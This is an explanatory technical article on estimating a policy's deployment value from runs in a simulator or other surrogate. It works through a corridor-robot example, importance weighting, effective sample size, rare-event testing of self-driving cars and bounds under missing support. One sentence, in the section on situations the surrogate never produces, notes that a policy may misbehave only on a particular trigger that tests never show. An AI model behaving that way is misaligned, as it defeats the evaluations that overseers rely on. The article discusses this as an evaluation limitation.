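# Evaluating a policy in a surrogate environment: support mismatch, distribution shift and the accuracy of the estimates

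## The quantity being estimated and the two environments

Surrogate evaluation is the practice of testing a decision-making system in one environment to estimate how well it will perform in another. Robotics teams run a controller in a physics simulator before using it on a real arm, and developers of insulin pumps try their dosing algorithms on virtual patients first. The usual reasons are cost and danger. Mahboob, Chen and Weng note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) that trials on physical robots are expensive and slow, and that safety limits what a team may try. A simulator can run many trials cheaply. However, the resulting score measures performance in the simulator, while the people who will rely on the system need to know how well it performs in use.

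The system under test is a *policy*, a possibly randomized rule that maps what an agent observes to the actions it takes. The *deployment environment* is where people will use the policy. The *surrogate environment*, which some papers call the assessment environment, is the simulator, test site or other stand-in.

### Markov decision processes, policies and values

Researchers commonly model an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a distribution over initial states. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state, and the reward function assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If earlier history matters, the modeller can include it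 in the state.

The drive home from work is an example. The state is the car's position, the traffic and the time of day, and the actions are the turns available at each junction. The transition probabilities include the chance that a queue has formed on the bridge by the time the car gets there. The reward could be minus one for every minute on the road, and the initial states are the conditions in which the driver might leave the office.

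One possible policy for this drive is to take the tunnel if the radio reports a queue and the bridge otherwise. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one trial, such as last Tuesday's drive. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward in a given environment. If the drive takes 30 minutes under this policy on four evenings out of five and 55 minutes on the fifth, the policy's value is −35.

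Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview of the field, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product. Leaving aside randomness in the rewards, it is

P(trajectory) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

where μ is the distribution over initial states, π(a|s) is the chance that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the transition probability. The policy contributes only the factors π, and the environment contributes all the others. To get the value, one multiplies each possible trajectory's probability by its total reward and adds up the results.

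Many papers also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below one. In an example of Murphy's, γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For tasks of a known, fixed length, γ can be 1. If γ is 1 and the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, the value of a policy equals its success rate.

Neither a driver nor a robot sees the whole state. The partially observable version of the model adds a rule that turns states into observations, and the policy has to act on those observations. Different states can look alike. Murphy points out that a picture of a door could have been taken in many places in a building.

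### One policy in two environments

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, write the two environments as two separate MDPs. With "dep" for deployment and "sur" for surrogate, and without the discount factors, they are

M_dep = (S_dep, A_dep, p_dep, r_dep, μ_dep)

M_sur = (S_sur, A_sur, p_sur, r_sur, μ_sur)

where S stands for the states, A for the actions and r for the rewards. All five parts may differ, so it is not obvious that one policy can run in both, and Deshmukh and colleagues set two conditions. Every action in the surrogate must also be an action in deployment. And the states of both environments must translate into a common representation, on which the policy operates. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, for example, the state consists of the robot's joint positions and velocities, and Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided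 Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, point out that these are also the inputs of the learned policy. Both conditions hold automatically when the surrogate is a restricted part of the deployment environment.

The conditions make a test possible but don't guarantee that it is accurate. They allow the transition probabilities, rewards and initial states to differ by any amount between the two environments. The deployment environment may also have actions that the surrogate lacks, and simulated runs give no evidence about what happens when the policy takes one of them.

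Surrogates that meet the conditions differ in how closely they resemble the deployment environment. The closest is the deployment environment itself, limited to a few chosen scenarios or to shorter runs. A *scenario* is the starting conditions of one trial: the task, the initial state, the objects and the user. Deshmukh and colleagues compare this kind of limited evaluation to a driving test, in which an examiner judges general ability from a handful of situations. Their experiments with simple video games used five start states and runs of ten steps. Other surrogates keep the states and actions but simplify the dynamics, with less randomness or fewer other agents. In one of Deshmukh and colleagues' navigation tasks, the surrogate for a square with two obstacles was an open field in which the agent's steps were twice as long. Separate simulations, such as the driving simulator CARLA and the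 computer models of human metabolism that developers use for diabetes treatment, are the farthest from deployment.

The UVA/Padova simulator, the best known of these metabolic models, is a detailed but incomplete surrogate. In MDP terms, the state covers the glucose and insulin in a patient's body, the action is an insulin dose, and the transitions come from equations for the stomach, gut, glucose and insulin. The starting conditions include the choice of patient from a virtual population of 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator also reproduces the errors of the glucose sensor and the pump. The US Food and Drug Administration first accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin control, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The acceptance applies to preclinical work on certain insulin treatments, according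 to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, so trials in people still follow.

The simulator's appeal is its speed. *Diabetes Technology*, a review, reports that it simulates 24 hours of treatment in under two seconds, but warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in patients. According to the review, simulation is useful for testing extreme situations and an algorithm's stability, and for ruling out inefficient options.

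The simulator's later history supports the warning. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), a fault that tends to make an aggressive dosing algorithm look safer than it is. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* recounts that in 2013 the developers changed how insulin acts at low glucose levels and added the hormone glucagon, which raises blood sugar. The same meal still produced an identical glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the simulator did not include variation over the day until the 2017 version.

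### The gap, in a corridor of ten steps

The *gap* is the policy's value in deployment minus its value in the surrogate:

gap = V_dep − V_sur

A negative gap means that the surrogate flatters the policy. A small example gives it numbers. A robot has to cross a corridor in ten steps. At each step it can move forward or wait, and the policy under test always moves forward. Each step forward ends in a fall with probability 0.01 in the simulator and 0.03 in the real corridor, whatever happened earlier. The reward is 1 for completing the tenth step and 0 otherwise, so the value is the success rate:

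V_sur = 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

V_dep = 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737

gap = 0.737 − 0.904 = −0.167

A difference of two percentage points per step grows to almost seventeen over the crossing because the robot must survive every step.

The gap depends on the policy as well as on the two environments. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the "reality gap" as the difference between the simulated and the real environment, measured by an average divergence between simulated and real transitions and another between simulated and real observations. It defines the "performance gap" as the difference between one policy's results in the two environments. If the robot's policy were to wait at the entrance for ever, it would fail in both corridors and its performance gap would be zero, although the corridors would differ as much as before. Evidence that a simulator predicts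 one policy's results well therefore does not automatically extend to another policy.

Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as an absolute value. The sign is worth keeping when deciding whether to deploy the robot, because overestimating its performance by 0.167 calls for a different response from underestimating it by the same amount.

### Why more simulated runs do not close the gap

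In practice nobody knows V_sur exactly either. A tester runs the policy n times in the surrogate and takes the average result. Call this average V̂. Its distance from the figure that the tester wants splits into two parts:

V̂ − V_dep = (V̂ − V_sur) + (V_sur − V_dep)

The difference V̂ − V_sur is the *sampling error*, which arises because the tester saw only n runs. The difference V_sur − V_dep is the gap with its sign reversed, and it does not depend on n.

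Statisticians describe the quality of an estimate with three quantities. *Bias* is the average of the estimate over many repetitions of the whole test, minus the true figure. *Variance* measures how widely the estimate scatters around its own average from one repetition to the next. *Mean squared error*, the criterion that *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adopts for policy evaluation, is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. For the plain average of n independent surrogate runs this gives

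mean squared error = σ²/n + gap²

where σ² is the variance of a single run's result. Hemo and colleagues state the underlying facts for averages in general: the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, and an average over samples from the wrong distribution converges on the expectation under that wrong distribution.

For the corridor, σ² is 0.904 × 0.096, or about 0.086, in the simulator and 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194, in deployment. The table lists the square roots of the variance and of the mean squared error, which give the typical size of the errors.

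| Number of crossings | Sampling error, simulated crossings | Total error, simulated crossings | Total error, real crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.191 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.167 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.167 | 0.0004 |

After ten thousand simulated crossings, the tester would typically report a success rate of 0.904, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.899 to 0.910. This interval is correct for the simulator, but the real success rate is 0.737, far outside it. More simulation would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

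With the numbers above, seven real crossings have a mean squared error of 0.194/7, or 0.0277, slightly below the 0.0279 that remains after unlimited simulation. Both estimates are poor, with a typical error of about 0.17. If the real chance of a fall were 0.012 per step instead of 0.03, the gap would be only −0.018, and the tester would need 308 real crossings to beat the simulator. The number of real trials a surrogate can replace therefore depends on the size of the gap, which the tester cannot determine from simulated runs alone.

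The same trade-off between variance and bias determines whether more elaborate estimates are more accurate. Mahboob and colleagues study a method that weights real trials unequally, using a simulator to help set the weights. They prove that it has a lower mean squared error than a plain average of the same number of real trials exactly when the weighting reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds.

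### Off-policy evaluation and training in simulation

Two better-known problems resemble this one. The first is *off-policy evaluation*. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) formally defines the task as using trajectories generated by one policy, the "behaviour policy", to estimate what a different policy would have achieved in the same environment. A hospital faces this task when it wants to judge a new treatment rule from records of past treatment. Off-policy evaluation changes the factors π in the product for the probability of a trajectory and keeps the environment's factors fixed, whereas testing in a surrogate does the reverse.

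*Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell, 2021) introduced the name *off-environment evaluation* for estimating a policy's value in one environment from runs in another. The two environments are MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities. When the policies differ instead, an evaluator who has both can usually compute how much more likely one is than the other to take a recorded action, and can weight the records accordingly. Nobody has a formula for the real corridor's transition probabilities, so the corresponding ratio for transitions has to be estimated from data.

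The term "on-policy" can be misleading here. Data are on-policy if the policy being evaluated gathered them, and in a single environment such data need no correction. Every run in a surrogate is on-policy in this sense, but the average can still be badly biased.

Hemo and colleagues distinguish policy optimisation, the search for the policy with the highest value, from policy evaluation, the estimation of a given policy's value. A simulator can be suitable for training a policy but not for evaluating one, or the reverse. Engineers often train robots across many deliberately varied simulators, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of possible real-world conditions. Mahboob and colleagues observe that much of the progress in transferring policies to real robots has come from such mismatched simulators, whereas the established evaluation methods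 work best with a simulator close to reality. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, an exact copy of the real world is not practically achievable, and transfer does not require one if the policy is robust to the differences.

But we still need to measure a robust policy's success rate. Katdare and colleagues stress that robust training does not guarantee performance in the target environment. Conversely, if the training simulator is harsher than the real corridor, the robot will do better in deployment than its simulated score, so the transfer succeeds even though the estimate is wrong.

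### How two environments can differ

The two corridors differ in a single respect. Real surrogates usually depart from deployment in several at once.

- **Proportions.** Both environments can contain the same situations at different frequencies, as when the floor is wet in one simulated run out of ten and in four real runs out of ten.
- **Support.** The *support* is the set of states, actions or transitions that occur with probability above zero, and deployment may include something outside the surrogate's support, such as a child who runs into the corridor.
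- **Dynamics.** The same action in the same state can have different consequences, for instance because a real robot's motors weaken as its battery drains, an effect that Aljalbout and colleagues say simulators rarely model.
- **Rewards.** The surrogate may count as success what a user would not, so the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommends criteria such as a lid that stays closed over whatever the simulator can easily check.
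- **Observations.** The policy may receive exact positions in the simulator and, in deployment, blurred camera images and depth readings that drop out on shiny surfaces.

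## The same situations in different proportions

The mildest difference between a surrogate and deployment is that the same scenarios occur in different proportions. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* if the policy does as well in each scenario in the surrogate as it does in deployment. The distribution of the recorded conditions (the covariates) changes, but the relation between those conditions and the outcomes stays the same.

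Testers often create this difference on purpose, because difficult scenarios reveal more faults. Suppose the corridor robot's developers worry about wet floors and make the floor wet in half of the simulated runs. Each step ends in a fall with probability 0.05 on a wet floor and 0.005 on a dry one, and this time both figures are correct in the simulator. The robot then completes its ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, on a wet floor and 0.995¹⁰, or 0.95, on a dry one. In the real corridor, the floor is wet for only one crossing in ten.

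V_sur = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

V_dep = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.915

The gap is +0.140, so the surrogate underestimates the success rate here. A team that required a success rate of 0.90 would reject a robot that meets the requirement.

### Importance weights

The tester can correct this error without any new runs. The *importance weight* of a scenario x is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the surrogate, w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_sur(x). If v(x) is the policy's success rate in scenario x, then

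V_dep = Σ P_dep(x) · v(x)

V_dep = Σ P_sur(x) · w(x) · v(x)

The second line follows from the first because P_sur(x) · w(x) equals P_dep(x). It is an average over the surrogate's scenarios, with each result multiplied by its weight, so the tester can estimate it from surrogate runs.

| Floor | Share of surrogate runs | Share of real crossings | Importance weight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
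| Wet | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.95 |

For the corridor the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.95 = 0.915, as it should be.

With a limited number of runs, testers usually divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of runs. Otherwise, a batch of 100 runs that happened to include 60 dry floors would give a success rate of about 1.07. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a slight bias that becomes negligible in large samples.

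### Effective sample size

Reweighting has a cost in precision. In the corridor a dry run counts nine times as much as a wet one, so the wet runs add little to the estimate. The *effective sample size* (ESS) expresses the loss as the number of runs, drawn directly from deployment, that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula for n runs is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ n / (1 + Var(w))

The formula comes from the simple case where all results have the same variance σ² and the weights are fixed numbers. The weighted average then has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)², which is σ²/ESS. In the corridor, the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.64, so the ESS is n/1.64, or 61 per cent of the number of runs.

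Extreme weights greatly reduce the ESS because the formula squares them. If the simulator had a dry floor in one run in a hundred, each dry run would have a weight of 90, and 1,000 runs would have an ESS of about 12. The estimate would depend almost entirely on the ten or so dry runs, and a single fall among them would lower it by about nine percentage points. Many small mismatches can reduce the ESS as much as one large one. If ten independent features of a scenario were each as mismatched as the floor, their weights would multiply and the ESS would drop to 0.61¹⁰, or 0.7 per cent, of the number of runs.

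Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the formula to a 1992 technical report and concluded that its derivation relies on too many approximations for it to be a reliable estimate. One of their objections is that it uses only the weights and ignores the results. In the corridor, results vary less on a dry floor than on a wet one, and the dry runs have the large weights, so the formula's figure of 61 per cent is too low. A direct calculation for large samples gives a true ESS of 91 per cent. If nine real crossings in ten were on a wet floor, the formula would still give 61 per cent, but the true figure would be 59.

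The formula can also give a high ESS when the estimate is badly wrong. With one dry run expected in every hundred, a batch of 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. All the weights in such a batch are equal, so the formula gives an ESS of 100, but the estimate is about 0.60 instead of 0.915. Testers can catch this by checking that every type of scenario occurred in the batch.

### Oversampling rare dangers

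The formula never gives an ESS above n, but as Elvira and colleagues point out, well-chosen weighted samples can give a more precise estimate than the same number of direct samples. Safety testers rely on this when they study rare accidents.

Suppose there is oil on the floor in one real crossing out of 1,000, and the robot falls in half of the oily crossings and never in the others. Its failure rate is 0.0005. Ten thousand ordinary runs would include about five falls, and the estimate would typically be off by 45 per cent of the true rate. If the tester instead puts oil down in half of the runs, about 2,500 of them end in a fall. Each oily run has a weight of 0.002, and the typical error drops to about 2.4 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.3 million runs to be as accurate, yet the formula gives an ESS of only 5,000.

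O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied this idea to self-driving cars in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). Ordinary sampling needs roughly 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a probability p with relative error ε, so estimating a probability of one in 100,000 with a 10 per cent error takes about ten million runs. The team trained models of human drivers on recordings of highway traffic, which gave them a distribution of normal behaviour. They then simulated two kilometres of a Californian highway with six vehicles, one of them under test, and counted a run as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold.

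The search method repeatedly drew scenarios, picked out the most dangerous ones and shifted the sampling distribution towards them. It ended up favouring scenarios in which traffic boxed in the car under test and the vehicles behind it were faster. Importance weights then converted the results into estimates for normal traffic. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, but the gain in precision depended on how rare the event was. For an event with a probability of about 12 in a million, 100,000 weighted runs had a standard error of 8.9 in a million, against 14.1 in a million for the same number of ordinary runs. For an event about 150 times as common, the weighted runs were no more precise than ordinary ones.

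A recent successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests whole trips through a town. The method starts with a simulation of natural traffic and identifies, at each critical moment, the vehicle most likely to crash with the car under test. It makes dangerous manoeuvres by that vehicle more likely and leaves the others alone. The weight of a run is the probability of the surrounding vehicles' actions in natural traffic divided by their probability in the altered traffic, multiplied over all time steps. Because the other vehicles behave naturally, their factors equal one, which helps to keep the weights from becoming extreme.

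In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team ran about 3,500 simulated laps with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. The weighting makes this estimate unbiased for the simulated natural traffic, but not necessarily for real roads. Liu and colleagues gave the system the true positions of surrounding objects instead of simulated camera and sensor data, so the estimate leaves out crashes that perception errors would cause.

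The rare event can also come from the policy's own randomness. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the parameters of language models to make unlikely outputs more frequent, then used importance weights to recover the original probabilities. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. The tester can compute the weights from the original and altered models, without modeling traffic or users. However, this gives the probability of an event only for given inputs, so an estimate for deployment also requires the frequencies of those inputs.

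### When the reweighted estimate is right

Reweighting recovers the policy's value in deployment if the tester knows how often each type of scenario occurs there, the surrogate produces all of those types, and the policy has the same success rate on each type in both environments.

Reweighting requires knowing how often each situation really occurs. If the real floor is wet in 20 per cent of crossings and the tester assumes 10, the reweighted estimate is still 0.915 but the true value is 0.880. Traffic researchers have records, though these need adjustment because they contain so few crashes. Liu and colleagues tuned how often simulated drivers make mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. Their simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan data. The match is encouraging but not fully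 independent evidence, because they tuned the simulation to match crash statistics.

For language models, the frequencies are harder to establish. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers weight their scores by actual use. Each subject in MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, would count in proportion to its share of use in a particular deployment. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cautions that writing down a distribution of inputs does not show that future conversations will follow it. What users type depends partly on the interface and on the model's earlier answers.

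That dependence creates a problem even where good records exist, because the policy affects how often some situations occur. A car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will face more vehicles cutting in than expected from the traffic records. Weights based on starting conditions avoid this problem as long as the policy does not affect those conditions.

One option is to evaluate safety without the missing frequencies. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of the set of dangerous scenarios, and shows that the crash rate is the same measure with each scenario weighted by its probability. Volume may be useful for comparing two driving systems, but a regulator can't work out from it how many crashes to expect.

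Reweighting requires full overlap, meaning that every scenario that occurs in deployment also occurs in the surrogate. A deployment scenario that never occurs in the surrogate has no finite weight, and reweighting the existing runs cannot supply its result.

**Equal performance within each type.** This premise is the hardest to check from simulated runs because it concerns results the tester has not yet seen. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) studied when it holds. They use the term *transportability* for the problem of when researchers can carry a causal effect measured in one population over to another. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles to learn the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can average the age-specific effects, weighted by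 New York's age distribution. This is the same calculation as the reweighting of wet and dry floors.

Suppose instead that age was not recorded and the researchers have only a measure of language skill, which is related to age but does not influence the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the cities differ in age, some correction may be necessary. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore argue that choosing the formula requires causal knowledge of why the populations differ. They represent that knowledge in a *selection diagram*, a causal diagram with markers pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Omitting a marker means assuming that the mechanism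 is the same.

The corridor can have an unrecorded variable too. Suppose that the success rate of 0.95 on a dry floor is an average over empty corridors, where the robot always succeeds, and crowded ones, where it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. One simulated dry run in four is crowded. In the real building the floor is dry mainly during working hours, and three dry crossings in four are crowded. The real success rate on a dry floor is then 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85. With the wet-floor rate still at 0.60, the value in deployment is

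V_dep = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.825

The reweighted estimate of 0.915 is 0.090 too high, while the raw score of 0.775 is only 0.050 too low. Correcting for the floor alone made the estimate worse because the two errors in the raw score partly cancelled each other.

If the tester also records crowding, reweighting by both variables gives the correct 0.825. But crowded dry runs then need a weight of 5.4, and the ESS falls from 61 to 26 per cent of the runs. Describing the scenarios in more detail makes equal performance more plausible, but it also makes the weights more extreme and means the tester has to find out more deployment frequencies.

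Real studies suggest that recorded variables rarely account for every difference between settings. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined 680 social science studies, which tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, and found that covariate shift could not fully explain the differences between sites. The remaining shift in outcomes was often smaller than the shift in the covariates, though, and the paper used this regularity to construct prediction intervals for new sites. The regularity may or may not hold between simulators and the real world. Testers who have some results from deployment can check how much the recorded variables explain by using the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It divides a drop in performance into a part due to changed frequencies and a part due to changed outcomes under the same recorded conditions. Reweighting can remove only the first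 part.

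## Situations the surrogate never produces

Statisticians also call the full overlap that reweighting requires *full support* or *positivity*. For scenarios, the condition is

P_dep(x) > 0 implies P_sur(x) > 0, for every scenario x

*Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support* (Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta, 2024) states the same condition for transitions. If taking action a in state s can lead to state s′ in deployment, it must also be able to lead to s′ in the simulator. If this fails for even one transition, the simulator has *deficient support*.

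This definition covers every state and action, which is more than a tester needs to evaluate one policy. If the robot never drives backwards, the simulator does not need to model reversing. A simulator can therefore have full support for one policy and deficient support for another. The definition also requires only that the probabilities be above zero. One wet floor in a million simulated runs is enough for full support, but wet floors would then be too rare for a useful estimate.

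### Where support is missing

The simplest case is a starting condition that the surrogate lacks, such as a wet floor. A surrogate made up of a few chosen scenarios, like the five start states in Deshmukh and colleagues' video-game tests, leaves out the other starting conditions by design.

The policy may also have actions in deployment that the simulator does not offer, such as pressing the button of a real lift. Simulators built from past data have a related weakness, because the data contain only what earlier policies did. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) compares such a simulator with real results for two groups of products. The simulated results for the deployed policy were better calibrated for products that had operated under that policy than for products that had operated under a baseline policy. Part of this difference is expected, because the second group's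 real outcomes came from the baseline policy. The comparison does not show whether missing data caused the rest.

Transitions can be missing from the surrogate even if every run starts from a familiar state. Le Pham Van and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets new kinds of places, weather or times of day, so that the simulator covers only a fraction of the transitions on real roads. The chance of meeting a rare event grows with the length of the run. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.01 probability that a child runs in front of the corridor robot, and that the simulator is accurate except that it contains no children. The robot then meets a child in about 8.4 per cent of real crossings, and the simulated runs give no evidence about how those crossings end.

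The policy may receive observations that the surrogate never generates. Low sun can blind the camera in the real corridor, while the simulator renders even lighting. The tester can still feed the policy recorded images of glare to see which action it picks, but this does not show whether the robot would then fall. A policy may also misbehave only in response to a particular trigger, and tests without the trigger cannot reveal this misbehavior.

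### Surplus situations and missing ones

The support condition, which Katdare and colleagues state as a premise of importance weighting, allows the surrogate to produce situations that never occur in deployment. Suppose the simulator puts ice on the floor in 20 per cent of runs, but the real corridor is heated and never icy. If the robot completes 10 per cent of icy crossings and 73.7 per cent of dry ones, its raw score is 0.61. Icy runs have an importance weight of 0/0.2 = 0 and dry runs have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the weighted average is 0.737, which matches the robot's success rate on dry floors. The only drawback is that the icy runs, a fifth of the total, contribute nothing to the estimate.

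Missing situations are a more serious problem. Suppose the developers have removed the ice and corrected the simulator's fall rate, so that the robot completes 0.737 of its dry crossings in both environments. The real floor is wet on 5 per cent of crossings, and the simulator has no wet floors. If v_wet is the success rate on a wet floor, then

V_dep = 0.95 × 0.737 + 0.05 × v_wet = 0.700 + 0.05 × v_wet

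The success rate v_wet could be anything from 0 to 1, so the value lies between 0.700 and 0.750. No number of simulated runs can narrow this range. Two buildings could have identical dry floors, but the robot could always fall on wet floors in one and never in the other. The simulator models both buildings equally well, and any given set of simulated results is just as likely in either case.

Statisticians say that the policy's value is *not identified* in this situation. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy's value as identified if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. In effect, the value is identified if infinite data would be enough to determine it.

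### The bias of the weighted estimate

A tester who applies importance weights anyway will get an estimate that may look normal. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) derives the error of this estimate for off-policy evaluation, where the data are logs of past decisions. A system such as a recommender receives a context x (a user and a request), picks an action y with probability π₀(y|x) and records the reward. An analyst who wants the value of a different policy π weights each recorded reward by π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). This gives the *inverse-propensity* estimate, where the propensity is the probability π₀(y|x).

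Let δ(x,y) be the average reward for action y in context x. For a given context, the expected value of the estimate is

Σ π₀(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] · δ(x,y) = Σ π(y|x) · δ(x,y)

where both sums run over the actions with π₀(y|x) > 0, because no other actions appear in the log. The true value is the same sum over all actions. Subtracting the true value from the expected estimate leaves

bias = −Σ π(y|x) · δ(x,y), over the actions with π₀(y|x) = 0

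which the analyst would then average over contexts. The result is what the analyst would get if every unsupported action earned a reward of exactly zero.

The derivation carries over to two environments, with scenarios in place of actions and the two environments' probabilities in place of the two policies':

bias = −Σ P_dep(x) · v(x), over the scenarios with P_sur(x) = 0

If the surrogate lacks certain transitions, the sum runs over all trajectories that contain at least one of them. An analyst who knows both policies can compute which actions the old policy never took. But even a tester who knows everything the simulator can produce can't identify all the transitions it lacks, because nobody has a complete list of what deployment can produce.

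In the corridor, dry runs have a weight of 0.95/1, so plain weighting gives 0.95 × 0.737 = 0.700. If the robot completes 20 per cent of its wet crossings, the true value is 0.710 and the bias is −0.05 × 0.2 = −0.010, which matches the formula. Dividing by the sum of the weights, known as *self-normalised* weighting, gives 0.737. This amounts to assuming that the robot does as well on wet floors as on dry ones, and the error is 0.05 × (0.737 − 0.2), or +0.027. This error does not shrink as the number of runs grows, unlike the slight bias of self-normalised weighting under full support.

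Whether a reward of zero is a cautious assumption depends on the scale. If the tester scores a success as 0 and a fall as −1, plain weighting gives 0.95 × (−0.263) = −0.250, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.750. The same runs now give the highest possible value instead of the lowest, because zero is the best score on this scale. When Sachdeva and colleagues used the estimate to train policies, shifting rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 made the trained policies much worse. In one of their examples, a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7, but 60 per cent of the bad policy's actions never appear in the log. If each of those actions earns −1, weighting omits a loss of 0.6 and estimates both policies at −0.1, even with unlimited data.

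Sachdeva and colleagues also show how to detect the problem from the average importance weight. Its expected value is one under full support, and deficient support lowers it by the probability of the unsupported situations. In the corridor the mean weight is 0.95, and the missing 0.05 is the share of wet crossings. The check works only if the tester calculated the frequency of dry crossings from records that include the wet ones. A tester who used only dry crossings would give every run a weight of one and miss the problem. Self-normalised weighting also hides the deficit unless the tester looks at the weights before normalising them.

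### Bounds that need no model of the missing part

Instead of a single number, the tester can report the whole range of values that the data allow. This is called *partial identification*, and much of the theory goes back to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1990. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply it to off-policy evaluation. They split the value into the contribution of the supported cases, V₁, which the data determine, and that of the unsupported cases, which they do not. If the unsupported cases have probability q and every result lies between ℓ and u, then

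V₁ + q·ℓ ≤ V ≤ V₁ + q·u

For the corridor, V₁ is 0.700, q is 0.05, ℓ is 0 and u is 1, which gives the range from 0.700 to 0.750 again. The width, q·(u − ℓ), does not depend on the number of runs. More runs only make the estimates of the two endpoints more precise.

A range this narrow is often enough for a decision. If the building's owner requires a success rate of 0.65, the robot qualifies, and if the owner requires 0.80, it fails, regardless of how it performs on wet floors. Its performance on wet floors affects the decision only if the required rate is between 0.700 and 0.750.

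The bounds depend on two inputs that simulated runs cannot supply: q, the share of crossings that are wet, and a limit on how bad or good a result can be. If the owner knows only that q is at most 10 per cent, the range widens to between 0.663 and 0.763. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, but a reward that includes damage may have no natural limits. If a fall on a wet floor could destroy electronics worth 20 successful crossings, so that ℓ is −20, the range is more than one unit wide and includes negative values.

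### What further assumptions buy

Tighter bounds require assumptions about the missing situations. The table shows what several such assumptions imply for the corridor, where the true value is 0.710.

| Assumption about wet floors | Resulting value in deployment | Includes the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate between 0 and 1 | 0.700 to 0.750 | Yes |
| No easier than dry floors | 0.700 to 0.737 | Yes |
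| Smoothness, L = 2 | 0.707 to 0.750 | Yes |
| Smoothness, L = 1 | 0.722 to 0.750 | No |
| A fitted model's prediction of 0.60 | 0.730 | No |

**Monotonicity.** The tester might assume that the robot does no better on wet floors than on dry ones. Khan and colleagues give a medical example, in which outcomes get steadily worse, or better, as a patient's risk score rises. For the corridor, the assumption lowers the upper limit to 0.737, which is the self-normalised estimate. Self-normalised weighting can therefore only overestimate the value if the missing situations are harder than the rest. However, the assumption may fail for some policies. For example, a robot that slows down when it detects water might fall less often on wet floors.

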